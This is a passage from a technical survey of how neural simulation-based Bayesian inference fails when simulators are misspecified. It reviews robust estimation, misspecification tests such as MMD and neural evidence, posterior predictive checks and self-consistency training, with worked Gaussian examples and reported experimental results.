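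Larger networks have not solved the problem either. Cannon and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they varied the number of layers and hidden units and the type of density estimator. In the image experiment, BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted images, though this may be due to its extra training data as well as its size. Its copies still differed, and on images with altered contrast they differed more than the copies of ResNet-50. When Ginjala and colleagues repeated their test with a speech model four times as large, the results from three seeds differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

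An *ensemble*, which averages the posteriors of several networks, helps if the networks make different errors. In the Gaussian example, suppose the coefficient of s² − 1 varies across seeds with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. At s² = 9, a large ensemble has the same center as the exact posterior but a standard deviation of about 0.41 instead of 0.0995. The ensemble approximates the exact posterior poorly, but its 95 percent intervals contain the true θ about 99 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the exact posterior. But if every network has the coefficient 0.05, the ensemble is no better than a single network, and its intervals contain the true θ only about 22 percent of the time.

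In Cannon and colleagues' experiments, ensembles reduced the failures in most settings but did not eliminate them. On the Gaussian task, an ensemble was not always more conservative than its average member. Cannon and colleagues also tried *sharpness-aware minimization*, a training method that looks for weights whose loss changes little when the weights change slightly. It helped posterior estimation on the Gaussian task but made the other two methods somewhat worse at high levels of distortion. On the five-parameter benchmark, it helped the other two methods but not posterior estimation.

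Kühmichel and colleagues also suggest comparing the members of an ensemble to see how much a result depends on the network and its training. If the members disagree about a real data set, at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because the networks may share the same error.

### Correcting the summaries before inference

Another approach is to change what the network receives. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* illustrates this with an epidemic model whose unknown parameters are the infection and recovery rates. The simulator assumes that health authorities record every case on time. In the distorted data, 5 percent of weekend cases appear in Monday's count instead. With 1,000 new cases a day, the record shows 950 on Saturday, 950 on Sunday and 1,100 on Monday.

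The total number of cases does not change, and the mean, the median, and the date and size of the peak change little. But the weekly jumps make the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each day's count follows the previous day's, much lower than in the simulations. A network that uses all these summaries receives a combination unlike any in its training data.

The paper's *robust neural posterior estimation* replaces the observed summaries with plausible simulated ones:

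1. Train a network q(θ | x) on simulated summaries in the usual way.
2. Train a second network to estimate q(x), the density of the simulated summaries.
3. Assume that each observed summary equals a simulated one plus an error. With probability one half, the error is negligible, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale where the simulated summary has a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise it comes from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, with a scale of 0.25.
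4. Use MCMC to draw sets of error-free summaries x̃ that are consistent with the observed summaries y, with probability proportional to p(y | x̃) q(x̃).
5. Give each x̃ to the first network and pool the resulting posteriors.

The first network then works mostly on inputs like those in its training data. The method also estimates the probability that each summary is misspecified. In the epidemic example, this probability was high for the autocorrelation and below one half for most other summaries, which could lead a scientist to examine the daily counts and notice the weekend pattern. The robust posterior was much narrower than the ordinary network's, so the method does not work simply by making posteriors wider.

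The paper tested the robust method on four problems, with 1,000 distorted data sets each. On all four, the method gave the true parameters more probability than ordinary neural posterior estimation did, and its intervals were less overconfident. Adding the same error model to the simulator before training worked nearly as well. Because the tests scored the methods against the true parameters, they do not show how much of the improvement came from reducing extrapolation error.

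Replacing an unusual summary does not correct the assumed model. In the Gaussian example, the method could replace a sample variance of 9 with one near 1, but the exact posterior for the corrected summaries would still be too narrow. Any extra width must come from the error model, which is itself an assumption. Also, if the simulator can match either of two summaries but not both, the data may not be enough to identify the faulty one.

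*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* combines this correction with training on simulations close to the observed data. A rough run of ABC, or a set of decision trees, first selects or weights the simulations used to train the network. This helps when a broad prior produces many useless simulations, as in one detailed model of a brain cell where 99.98 percent of simulations had at least one undefined summary. If the summaries are incompatible, even the nearest simulations may be far from the data, so the method still applies the robust correction after training. The combination was more stable and accurate than standard methods on two synthetic problems and one real one.

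These methods give up some or all of the speed of amortized inference. Khoo and colleagues note that many robust methods either use the observed data in training or add a separate error model. The original robust method can reuse its trained networks but needs a new MCMC run for each data set. With preconditioning, the analyst must also select new simulations and retrain the network each time.

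## Testing whether real inputs could have come from the assumed process

Robust methods take extra time and add their own assumptions, so it helps to know first whether the real data differ from the simulations. An analyst can check this using only the real inputs, without knowing the true parameters. Four common tests start from the hypothesis that the real data were drawn from the prior predictive distribution p(x), and flag the data if they would be very unusual under that distribution.

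| Test | Input | Statistic | Threshold | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior predictive plot | One real data set | Position of each summary among the simulated values | The analyst's judgment, or a quantile | Unusual combinations of ordinary values |
| Density model | One real data set | Density of the real data under a model fitted to simulations | A low quantile of the densities of held-out simulations | Data that are too regular, or that consist of many values |
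| Classifier | Many real data sets | Accuracy at telling real data from simulated data | An accuracy that guessing would rarely reach | Differences too small for the number of real data sets |
| MMD between learned summaries | One or more real data sets | Distance between real and simulated summaries | A high quantile of the distances between sets of simulations | Anything the summaries leave out |

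### Prior predictive checks

In a *prior predictive check*, the analyst draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator on each draw, plots a histogram of each summary and marks where the real value falls. Deistler and colleagues point out that this needs no trained network and that the simulations can often be reused as training data. The thrown ball fails the check if a gust that the simulator doesn't model carries it too far, or if someone throws it backward, which the prior rules out. In both cases the real value falls outside the histogram, and the analyst can't tell from the plot whether the simulator or the prior is at fault.

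Deistler and colleagues warn that such a quick check may miss higher-order discrepancies. Suppose two summaries each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the simulations, with a correlation of 0.95. Real values of 1.5 and −1.5 look ordinary in separate histograms, but their difference is about 9.5 standard deviations from its mean in the simulations. A scatter plot of the two summaries would show this, but 20 summaries require 190 such plots, and an unusual combination of three summaries may not appear in any of them.

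A broad prior also weakens the check. In the Gaussian example, an instrument that adds 1 to every reading shifts the posterior by about ten posterior standard deviations, but it shifts the sample mean by only one standard deviation of the prior predictive distribution. A test that flags sample means beyond ±1.97, which gives 5 percent false alarms, would flag only about 17 percent of these faulty data sets.

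### Density models

A density model can detect unusual combinations. Deistler and colleagues suggest training a network on the simulations to estimate p(x), then suspecting the simulator if the real data have an exceptionally low density compared with the training data. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) turns this idea into a test with a stated false-alarm rate. The method gets its name from the Bayesian term for p(x) at the observed data, the model's *evidence*.

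1. Fit a *normalizing flow* h(x), a neural network that represents a probability density, to simulated data sets by minimizing the average of −log h(x).
2. Compute h(x) for M held-out simulations and for the real data.
3. Let p be the share of held-out simulations whose density is lower than that of the real data.
4. Raise an alarm if p is below a chosen level α, such as 0.05.

If the real data come from the assumed process, they are equivalent to one more simulation, and p is roughly uniform between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate is therefore about α, however badly the flow fits. A poor fit leads instead to missed faults. According to the paper, some of these are to be expected, because the training loss heavily penalizes a flow for giving too little density to data that the simulator produces. As a result, the flow tends to give too much density to rare data, which is where real data from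 another process are likely to fall.

Another weakness is that the test flags only low densities. In the Gaussian example, suppose the density model takes all 100 readings as input and the real noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. The readings then cluster more tightly than in the simulations, so their joint density is higher than that of almost every simulated data set, and p is close to 1. A density model of the sample variance would flag the readings, because a variance of 0.25 is about five standard deviations below the expected value of 1.

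### Classifiers

A *classifier two-sample test* trains a classifier to distinguish real data sets from simulated ones and measures its accuracy on held-out cases. If both kinds come from the same process, the classifier can only guess. With 100 held-out cases, each equally likely to be real or simulated, guessing gets 59 or more right less than 5 percent of the time, so 59 is a reasonable threshold for concluding that the processes differ. The analyst does not need to choose in advance which feature to compare, because the classifier searches for differences.

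Training and testing a classifier to tell real data sets from simulated ones requires many real data sets. In the Gaussian example with a real noise standard deviation of 3, the best possible classifier given only the sample mean is right about 50.9 percent of the time. An analyst would need about 18,000 held-out cases, half of them real, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that small an advantage over guessing. A classifier that also received the sample variance would make almost no mistakes.

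Neural evidence estimation also uses a classifier, but here the classifier tries to distinguish simulated data from data drawn from the fitted flow. An accuracy near 50 percent suggests that the flow models the simulations well, but it is no evidence that the simulator matches the world, because neither group contains real data.

### Maximum mean discrepancy between learned summaries

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions compares average similarities:

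MMD² = E[ k(z, z′) ] + E[ k(y, y′) ] − 2 E[ k(z, y) ]

Here z and z′ are independent draws from one distribution, y and y′ are independent draws from the other, and the kernel k measures how similar two points are, with its largest value when they coincide. If the distributions are the same, the three averages cancel. If the distributions differ, points are on average more similar to others from their own distribution, and the result is positive.

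*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* applies this distance to summaries that a network learns during training. A summary network h compresses each data set x into a short vector h(x), and a second network turns that vector into a posterior. The usual loss rewards only informative summaries, so their distribution can take any shape. The paper adds a term that gives them a known one:

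loss = E[ −log q(θ | h(x)) ] + γ · MMD²( distribution of h(x), N(0, I) )

N(0, I) is a Gaussian whose components are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and γ sets the weight of the added term. Training still uses only simulated data. The added term is meant to map ordinary data sets into one compact region, so that unusual ones land outside it. According to the paper, the term reshapes the summaries without losing information, and in its experiments the posteriors stayed accurate on simulated data. The paper on neural evidence estimation criticizes the loss as "based more in intuition than logic".

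After training, the analyst tests N real data sets as follows:

1. Simulate a large number of new data sets and compute their summaries.
2. Compute the summaries of the N real data sets and estimate their MMD from the simulated summaries.
3. Simulate N data sets to stand in for the real ones and estimate their MMD in the same way. Repeat this many times to obtain the null distribution, which shows how large the MMD tends to be when the model is right.
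4. Raise an alarm if the MMD of the real data exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the null distribution.

This fixes the false-alarm rate at α. The miss rate, β, depends on how the real process differs from the assumed one, which the analyst does not know. The analyst can estimate β only for particular wrong models, by simulating data from them. The *power* of the test against such a model is 1 − β, the chance of an alarm. According to the paper, power will generally be low when there are few real data sets.

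With a single real data set, z and z′ are the same point, so the first term is constant. The second term does not involve the real data. The MMD therefore depends only on the average similarity between the real summary and the simulated ones. This average is a simple estimate of the density of simulated summaries at the real summary, so the method is a density test on learned summaries.

### Two summaries or four

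The paper examined the choice of summaries using a two-dimensional Gaussian model with 100 observations per data set, where the task was to infer the two means. The training model had a standard Gaussian prior and a noise variance of 1. The test data departed from this model by increasing amounts, with a different prior, a different noise variance, or some observations replaced with draws from a skewed distribution.

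| | Wrong prior | Wrong noise variance or replaced observations |
|---|---|---|
| Two summaries | MMD rises | MMD does not rise; posterior error stays fairly small |
| Four summaries | MMD rises | MMD rises; posterior error is larger |

With two summaries, the network discards the information about the spread. With four, it can keep that information, which makes the fault detectable but gives the second network unfamiliar inputs. The paper advises using many summaries when detecting a simulation gap matters most, and few when the network should tolerate one.

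"Posterior error" here is the distance from the mean of the assumed model's exact posterior. When the real noise is larger than assumed, that posterior is too narrow, so the small error with two summaries does not show that the result is safe to trust.

The trade-off arises because the same summaries are used for both inference and testing. An analyst could avoid it by giving the inference network a few summaries and running a separate test on a larger set. Neural evidence estimation already separates testing from inference, because its density model is independent of the inference network.

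An appendix to the paper gives a small example of a wrong assumption that the summary cannot reveal. The model assumes that two readings each have variance 2 around an unknown mean, but the real variances are 1 and 3. The summary is the average of the two readings, which has variance 1 around that mean in both cases. A difference between the distributions of summaries implies a difference between the distributions of data, but the data distributions can also differ when the summary distributions match.

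The same is nearly true of the sample mean in the Gaussian example. When the real noise has a standard deviation of 3, an alarm beyond ±1.97 goes off hardly more often than it does on simulated data. The sample variance has an expected value of 1 under the assumed model and a standard deviation of √(2/99), or about 0.142. The real data give a sample variance of about 9:

(9 − 1) / 0.142 ≈ 56

The network whose 95 percent intervals have 49 percent coverage would pass a test on the sample mean. But the sample variance of the same 100 readings lies about 56 standard deviations from its expected value under the network's simulator, so one data set is enough to reject that simulator.

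### Tumor cells and COVID-19

The paper also tested the method on a simulator of cancer cells and the surrounding connective-tissue (stromal) cells. The task is to infer three rates that control the numbers of cells. Researchers had already chosen four summaries: the number of cells of each type, and the mean and maximum distance from a stromal cell to the nearest cancer cell. A small network only had to transform these into a roughly Gaussian vector.

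In the altered data, some cancer cells were missing, as happens when the core of a tumor dies. The MMD rose with the share of affected regions. When 75 percent of regions were affected, its distribution did not overlap with the null distribution, so the power was essentially 1. The fault was easy to detect here because removing cancer cells directly changes the cell count and the distances.

A harder test used a model of the first months of COVID-19 in Germany, with 192 learned summaries of each simulated epidemic. To estimate the miss rate, *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* simulated 1,000 epidemics from each of three altered models, each lacking one component of the original, and then resampled one, two or five epidemics at a time. The table gives the power (one minus the miss rate) at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

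| Component missing from the process that produced the data | One epidemic | Two epidemics | Five epidemics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | About 100% |
| Errors and delays in observation | 78.9% | 80.4% | About 100% |
| A compartment for carriers | 63.1% | 69.0% | About 100% |

With five simulated epidemics, the test almost never missed any of the three faults, but Germany had only one real epidemic in the spring of 2020. For the cases reported from March 1 to April 21, the MMD fell in the middle of the null distribution, and the researchers concluded that the model was well specified for this period.

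That conclusion is too strong for a test on one data set. If the full model is right, the test raises no alarm 95 percent of the time. If the real epidemic followed the model without interventions, the test would raise no alarm only 0.2 percent of the time, so the absence of an alarm favors the full model over that alternative by about 475 to 1. But the model without carriers would produce no alarm 37 percent of the time, so the same result favors the full model over it by only about 2.6 to 1. The real epidemic may also have differed from the full model in ways that none of the three alternatives covers.

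### Two tests from 2026

The paper on neural evidence estimation argues that the MMD between summaries is too noisy without many independent data sets, which are unlikely to be available for a pandemic. Its own test needs only one data set, but it also missed many faults. The researchers simulated 1,000 outbreaks, each in a population of 100 over 10 time steps, using a standard model in which people go from susceptible to infected to recovered. They tested each outbreak against that model and four others, correcting for the number of tests.

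| Model under test | Alarms at α = 0.05 |
|---|---:|
| The true model | 3.6% |
| Risk of infection does not depend on the number infected | 42.0% |
| Infected people never recover | 41.9% |
| Recovered people can become susceptible again | 3.7% |
| Infection has an incubation period | 35.1% |

The test usually missed each of the four alternatives. It almost never rejected the model with renewed susceptibility, which behaves like the true one if people lose immunity very slowly. Doubling α to 0.1 raised the alarm rate for the second model in the table only from 42.0 to 42.6 percent, so the strictness of the original threshold was not the main cause of the misses. The paper suggests that many of the simulated data sets were ambiguous, for example because no outbreak occurred.

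The researchers then studied a real influenza epidemic on the island of Tristan da Cunha in 1971. Of 284 islanders, 273 fell ill, and 92 fell ill twice. The researchers compared six models of reinfection with a baseline in which reinfection is impossible. The baseline had a p-value of 0.0425, which rose to 0.149 after a correction for testing seven models. The test therefore did not reject the baseline, even at the 10 percent level. Without the correction, seven independent tests at the 5 percent level would give at least one false alarm 30 percent of the time.

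The baseline is certainly wrong, since 92 people caught influenza twice. But the test used only the daily number of cases, not the record of reinfections. The researchers averaged the daily numbers over three-day windows, reducing 59 values to 20, because density models work poorly with many values. Comparing the models was more informative. The ratio of two models' evidence, called a *Bayes factor*, strongly favored five of the six alternatives over the baseline. Such a comparison can show that another model explains the data better, but not that the better model is right.

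Khoo and colleagues instead use the MMD to compare individual observations within a single data set. They train a network that takes a data set's summary and predicts the averages of 512 numerical features across its observations. The statistic is the squared distance between the predicted and actual averages, which approximates an MMD. The threshold is a quantile of this statistic on held-out simulations.

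Because the prediction depends on the summary, the test compares the real observations with simulations that have the same summary, rather than with all simulations the prior allows. In the Gaussian example, readings with sample mean x̄ should follow N(x̄, 0.99). Real readings with a standard deviation of 3 clearly do not, so the test could detect the mismatch even if the inference network receives only the sample mean. However, the statistic ignores the order of the observations, so it is poorly suited to detecting correlation between successive readings.

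Khoo and colleagues tested their method on data sets of 100 two-dimensional Gaussian observations, replacing about 20 percent of them with outliers. The test often missed outliers close to the rest of the data. Because the method corrects the summary only when the test detects a problem, the posterior error grew as the outliers moved away, then dropped suddenly once they were far enough for the test to detect them.

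### Alarms and harm

A larger MMD does not necessarily mean a larger error in the posterior, though the two rose together on the drift-diffusion model of decisions. The summaries' MMD was 0.45 for clean data, 1.18 for slow responses, 2.33 for a mixture of fast and slow responses, and 2.68 for fast guesses, and the network's distance from the exact posterior increased in the same order.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* reports a less consistent result from an experiment with images. A network learned to infer 20 style parameters of handwritten digits, which might describe features such as slant or thickness, from simulated images of the digits 0 to 4. The researchers then tested it on more extreme styles and on new digits. One version received only the image, and the other also received the digit's identity. The error is the root-mean-square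 difference between the inferred and true style parameters.

| Test images | MMD, image only | Error, image only | MMD, digit given | Error, digit given |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Like the training images | 0.020 | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.124 |
| Extreme styles | 1.592 | 0.418 | 0.165 | 0.896 |
| Digit 5 | 4.031 | 0.860 | 2.576 | 1.050 |
| Digit 6 | 3.485 | 0.973 | 2.248 | 1.223 |
| Digit 7 | 3.786 | 0.993 | 2.033 | 1.021 |
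| Digit 8 | 3.873 | 0.844 | 2.393 | 0.917 |
| Digit 9 | 5.702 | 0.745 | 2.470 | 0.693 |

Both the MMD and the error were higher for every kind of unfamiliar image. Among the new digits, however, the 9s had the highest MMD and the lowest error when the network received only the image. When it also received the digit, extreme styles had one-fifteenth the MMD of the 9s but a larger error. The paper calls its measure a reliable proxy for the trustworthiness of the posterior. These results support using it as a warning, but not as a measure of how wrong the posterior is.

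No test on inputs alone can measure, in general, how much a mismatch harms the network's inferences, because a harmless fault and a serious one can produce the same distribution of inputs. In the Gaussian example, suppose the real parameters follow N(1, 1) instead of N(0, 1). The network's 95 percent intervals still contain the true parameter about 95 percent of the time. Now suppose the parameters do follow N(0, 1), but the instrument adds 1 to every reading. The intervals then almost never contain the true parameter. The readings have the same distribution in both cases, so any test on them would raise an alarm equally often.

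When data sets are large, a test can also reject the assumed process over a trivial mismatch. If each data set had a million readings and the real noise variance were 1.01 instead of the assumed 1, the sample variance would lie about seven standard deviations from its expected value under the assumed process, yet the 95 percent intervals would still have 94.9 percent coverage.

With small data sets, a test can miss a serious fault. If there are only 10 readings and the real noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, coverage falls to about 82 percent, but a test on the sample variance with a 5 percent false-alarm rate detects the fault only about 58 percent of the time. More readings would solve that problem, but they would not help with the instrument that reverses the sign of every reading, because the reversal leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. No test of the inputs can detect the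 reversal more often than the test raises false alarms.

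## Checking and adapting the posterior with unlabelled real data

Unlike tests on the inputs, a *posterior predictive check* uses the posterior that the scientist will report. It simulates new data from that posterior and compares them with the real data. Neither kind of test needs the true parameters. Unlabeled real data can also help train the network. One group of methods makes the network's posteriors satisfy Bayes' theorem on those data, and another makes the network treat real and simulated data alike.

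### Posterior predictive checks

1. Give the real data set to the network and draw a parameter from the posterior it returns.
2. Run the simulator at that parameter to obtain a replicated data set.
3. Compute a chosen summary of the replicated data set.
4. Repeat many times, and see where the same summary of the real data falls among the replicated values.

A posterior is usually much narrower than the prior, so data sets replicated from it vary less than those in a prior predictive check, and a mismatch with the real data is easier to see.

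The result of a posterior predictive check depends heavily on which summary it compares. In the Gaussian example with a real noise standard deviation of 3, the replicated sample variances are close to 1 and the real one is about 9, so a check on the variance fails. A check on the sample mean x̄ almost never fails, because the posterior has already moved to match it. The replicated means center on 0.990x̄ with a standard deviation of √(1/101 + 1/100), or about 0.141, so the real mean falls outside their central 95 percent only if it is at least about 28 away from zero. If an instrument adds 7 to every reading, a prior predictive check on the sample mean will usually detect the shift, but a posterior predictive check on the sample mean will not.

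### Whether the model or the network is at fault

The check fails when data simulated from the reported posterior do not resemble the real data. This may be because the simulator cannot produce data like these, or because the network returned the wrong parameters.

Both can happen with the same data set. An example is a set of 100 readings with a sample mean of 0.5 and a sample variance s² of 9, analysed by the network that wrongly adds 0.05(s² − 1) to its posterior mean. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the replicated summaries.

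| Summary | Real value | Replicated from the network's posterior | Replicated from the exact posterior |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sample mean | 0.5 | 0.90 ± 0.14 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
| Sample variance | 9 | 1.00 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.14 |

The network's posterior fails on both summaries. The exact posterior fails only on the variance, so the variance failure comes from the model and the other failure from the network.

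Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, give an example in which the error came only from the network. They trained a network on 32,768 runs of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which uses seven parameters to describe the voltage of a nerve cell. They tested it on data from the same simulator, run at parameter values that were rare in training. The simulator could therefore reproduce the data, but the replicated voltage traces did not match the observed ones. The predictions became accurate when they changed only how they trained the network.

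If the likelihood can be computed, an analyst with real data can separate the two causes by running a *reference sampler*, usually an MCMC program, on the same data set with the same prior and likelihood. The network is wrong if its draws differ from the sampler's, and the model is wrong if data simulated from the sampler's draws do not resemble the real data. The comparison on contaminated reaction times, where the network and Stan gave different results on fast guesses, was a test of the network.

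If the likelihood can't be computed, or there is too little time to run a sampler on every data set, an analyst can still search for a parameter whose simulations match the real summaries. If the real sample mean is 7 and the network returns a posterior around 2, a few simulations at θ = 7 will show that the simulator can produce such data. Failing to find a match is weaker evidence that the simulator can't produce the data, because the search may have missed the parameters that would match.

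### Wrong posteriors that reproduce the data

The check can pass even when the parameters are wrong. It passes for every summary with the instrument that reverses the sign of every reading, because data simulated at −θ have the same distribution as the real data.

A faulty network can also pass a posterior predictive check when the simulator is perfect. Early epidemic data determine only the difference between the transmission and recovery rates, so a network that returned only high values of both, with the right difference, would reproduce the data as well as the exact posterior does. A reference sampler would also return lower values with the same difference, showing that the network's posterior is far too narrow.

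### Three targets for a robust method

A method that adapts a network to real data needs a definition of the right answer. Elsemüller and colleagues distinguish three possible targets:

- *The exact posterior* of the assumed model for the observed data, proportional to p(x | θ) p(θ).
- *A posterior for adjusted data*, proportional to p(x̃ | θ) p(θ), where x̃ is the observed data with noise or contamination removed.
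- *A posterior under an adjusted prior*, proportional to p(x | θ) p̃(θ), where p̃ is a prior that fits the observed data better.

The same reading can lead to very different posteriors. Suppose the prior is N(0, 1), the noise variance is 1, and the reading is 6, more than four standard deviations from the prior predictive mean. One analyst accepts the assumed model. A second thinks the reading is faulty and replaces it with 2. A third thinks the prior is wrong and uses N(5, 1) instead.

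| Target | Posterior mean | Error if the reading is faulty and θ = 1 | Error if the prior is wrong and θ = 5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact posterior | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted data | 1.0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Adjusted prior | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

Each adjustment is ideal in one of the two cases and worse than no adjustment in the other.

 The reading is 6 either way, so unlabeled data cannot settle which adjustment is right, as Garg and colleagues' impossibility result implies.

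The table also shows why a method should be judged against its own target. A reference sampler returns the exact posterior, so it is the right standard only for methods meant to approximate that posterior. A method that successfully removes contamination should give a different posterior, so it should be compared with the posterior for clean data or, if known, the true parameters.

Ordinary neural posterior estimation targets the exact posterior. Robust neural posterior estimation, which replaces unusual summaries with plausible simulated ones, targets a posterior for adjusted data. So does the correction by Khoo and colleagues, which changes the summaries, but not the network, after training. Elsemüller and colleagues describe a third group of methods, which target a posterior under an adjusted prior. They include in it a method that first uses approximate Bayesian computation to discard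 poorly fitting parameter values. They add that deciding what the adjusted prior should be is harder than deciding what clean data should look like.

### The self-consistency loss

Mishra and colleagues aim at the exact posterior. Their method starts from Bayes' theorem, rearranged and written in logarithms:

log p(x) = log p(θ) + log p(x | θ) − log p(θ | x), for every θ

The left side does not contain θ, so the right side must have the same value at every θ. If the network's posterior q(θ | x) replaces the exact one, the right side generally varies with θ, and the amount of variation indicates how wrong the network is. The *self-consistency loss* at a data set x is the variance

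V(x) = Var[ log p(θ) + log p(x | θ) − log q(θ | x) ], where θ is a draw from the network's current posterior

Computing V(x) requires the data but not the true parameter, so the analyst can use real data sets.

For the Gaussian network with the extra term, V(x) averages about 0.005 on simulated data. When the sample variance is 9, the extra term shifts the posterior by 0.4, and V(x) rises to 0.4² × 101, or about 16. V(x) therefore provides a strong training signal for correcting an error that hardly affected the validation loss.

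Mishra and colleagues prove that the ratio p(θ) p(x | θ) / q(θ | x) is constant in θ only if q is the exact posterior. If the ratio equals a constant A, then q(θ | x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / A. Since q must integrate to 1 over θ, and p(θ) p(x | θ) integrates to p(x), A must equal p(x), which makes q the exact posterior.

The proof requires the draws of θ to cover every region where the exact posterior has probability, but draws from the network's own posterior may miss some of these regions. For example, a ball that lands at 13 meters could have come from a low throw or a high one. If the network returned only the peak for the low throw, with the right shape, the expression would be constant across its draws and the estimated loss would be zero. The ordinary loss on simulated throws guards against missing a peak, but only for distances that the simulator often produces.

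The full training loss adds the two parts:

E[ −log q(θ | x) ] over simulated pairs + λ · E[ V(x) ] over real data sets

The exact posterior minimizes both terms, whatever process produced the real data, so in principle the weight λ does not favor one term at the expense of the other. The weight is used to keep training stable, because V(x) can be extreme while the network is still inaccurate. For a difficult image problem, Mishra and colleagues kept λ at 0 for the first few passes through the data, then gradually raised it to 1.

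### The normal-means experiment

Mishra and colleagues tested the method on a problem with ten unknown means. The prior for each mean is N(0, 1), and a data set contains one noisy measurement of each mean, with noise variance 1. They trained one network on 1,024 simulated pairs. A second network also received 32 unlabeled data sets centered on 3 in every dimension. They tested both on new data sets centered on values from 0 to 11 and compared the results with the exact posterior.

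The ordinary network failed once the observations centered on 2 or more, and its posterior collapsed to almost zero width. Such data are not very far out, since about 3 percent of simulated data sets lie at least as far from the center as one with all ten measurements equal to 2, though in other directions. With the added loss, the network's posterior stayed close to the exact one even when the observations centered on 11, well beyond its labeled and unlabeled training data.

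As few as four unlabeled data sets gave a clear improvement. With 100 means instead of ten, the method still helped considerably but was no longer nearly perfect. It needed unlabeled data that differed at least slightly from the simulations, since data centered on 0 gave the network little new information.

The added loss removes the network's extrapolation error but does not correct the assumed model. If observations near 11 come from true means near 11, the exact posterior for each mean under that model centers on 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. That center is almost eight standard deviations from the truth, because the wrong prior shrinks the estimate halfway to zero. The improved network approximates this posterior accurately, so it makes the same error.

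In the Gaussian example with a real noise standard deviation of 3, perfect self-consistency would raise the coverage of the network with the extra term from 22 percent to only 49 percent, the coverage of the exact posterior.

### Results on real data

On real data, the benefit depended more on which data sets were used in training. Mishra and colleagues modeled yearly changes in the number of air passengers from 15 European countries to the United States, using the previous year's change, household debt and income per person. They trained on 1,024 simulations and used Stan as the reference sampler. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the network's posterior and Stan's, averaged over all 15 countries. This distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

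| Parameter | No real data | 4 countries | 8 countries | 15 countries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Intercept | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| Effect of the previous change | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Effect of income | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.013 |
| Log of the noise level | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.011 |

The network almost matched Stan when the self-consistency loss included all 15 countries. When the loss included four, the distance for the noise level fell by only 7 percent. The near-perfect results therefore apply to countries whose data were used in training, and generalization was weaker than in the normal-means experiment.

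Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, found the same pattern when estimating log p(x), which scientists use to compare models. Their data came from 17 people who had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words. They compared the networks' estimates with those from bridge sampling, which computes p(x) from MCMC draws. Without real data in training, the networks underestimated log p(x). Adding data from all 17 people to the training made the estimates almost exact, while adding data from only ten left somewhat larger errors for the other seven.

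Continuing to train a network whenever new data arrive can undo earlier gains. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026), in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, trained a regression network on one simulated and nine real sources of data in turn. By the end, its posteriors for the earlier sources were often worse than those of a network trained only on simulations. Storing a small subset of data from each earlier source and reusing it in training largely prevented this. In a study of reaction times, where the sources resembled one another, the posteriors for earlier sources did not noticeably worsen even without stored data.

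### When the likelihood is also learned

All these guarantees require a computable likelihood. In that case an analyst could also run MCMC, so the network's main advantage is speed. Most users of simulation-based inference would have to train a second network, q(x | θ), to approximate the likelihood.

The proof then fails, because two wrong networks can be consistent with each other. Suppose the posterior network always returns the prior and the likelihood network gives the same density at every θ. The terms log p(θ) and −log q(θ | x) cancel and the rest does not depend on θ, so the self-consistency loss is zero. The ordinary losses rule out this solution on simulated data. On unusual real data, however, the likelihood network is extrapolating too, and the self-consistency loss may pull the posterior toward the likelihood network's errors.

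In the normal-means experiment, self-consistency still helped when Mishra and colleagues learned the likelihood, but the posteriors were less accurate than with a known likelihood, especially in their width. Kucharský and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent. In the word-recognition study, the version with a learned likelihood did not improve, even with data from all 17 people.

They suggest that the likelihood network must be accurate near the exact posterior, whose location nobody knows in advance. Training the network on parameters from a broader prior can partly help, because it provides examples at more extreme parameter values without changing the likelihood the network is supposed to learn. In their Gaussian experiments, this sometimes made self-consistency more useful. They also propose alternating between estimating the posterior and retraining the likelihood network on new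 simulations with parameters drawn from that estimate, but they have not tested this.

### Aligning real and simulated summaries

Alignment methods do not need a likelihood. They train the summary network h so that real and simulated data sets produce similar summaries:

loss = E[ −log q(θ | h(x)) ] over simulated pairs + λ · D( simulated summaries, real summaries )

One version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) for D. The *domain-adversarial* version trains a classifier to distinguish real summaries from simulated ones while training the summary network to make the classifier fail. Both versions ignore whatever distinguishes real data from simulations, so they target a posterior for adjusted data.

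Aligning the summaries of simulated and real data is useful if the feature that distinguishes the two carries no information about the parameter. In the Gaussian example with a real noise standard deviation of 3, that feature is the sample variance. A summary network that drops the variance and keeps the mean aligns the two sets of summaries almost perfectly and removes the extrapolation error.

Alignment can do harm when the prior is wrong, because then the informative summary has different distributions for real and simulated data. Suppose the real parameters follow N(3, 1) instead of N(0, 1). The summary |x̄ − 1.5|, where x̄ is the sample mean, has exactly the same distribution for real and simulated data. Using it raises validation loss by only about 0.15 nats, because most simulated means lie below 1.5. But a real data set with a mean of 3 gets the same summary as one with a mean of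 0, so the network, trained under the N(0, 1) prior, puts about 99 percent of its posterior near 0.

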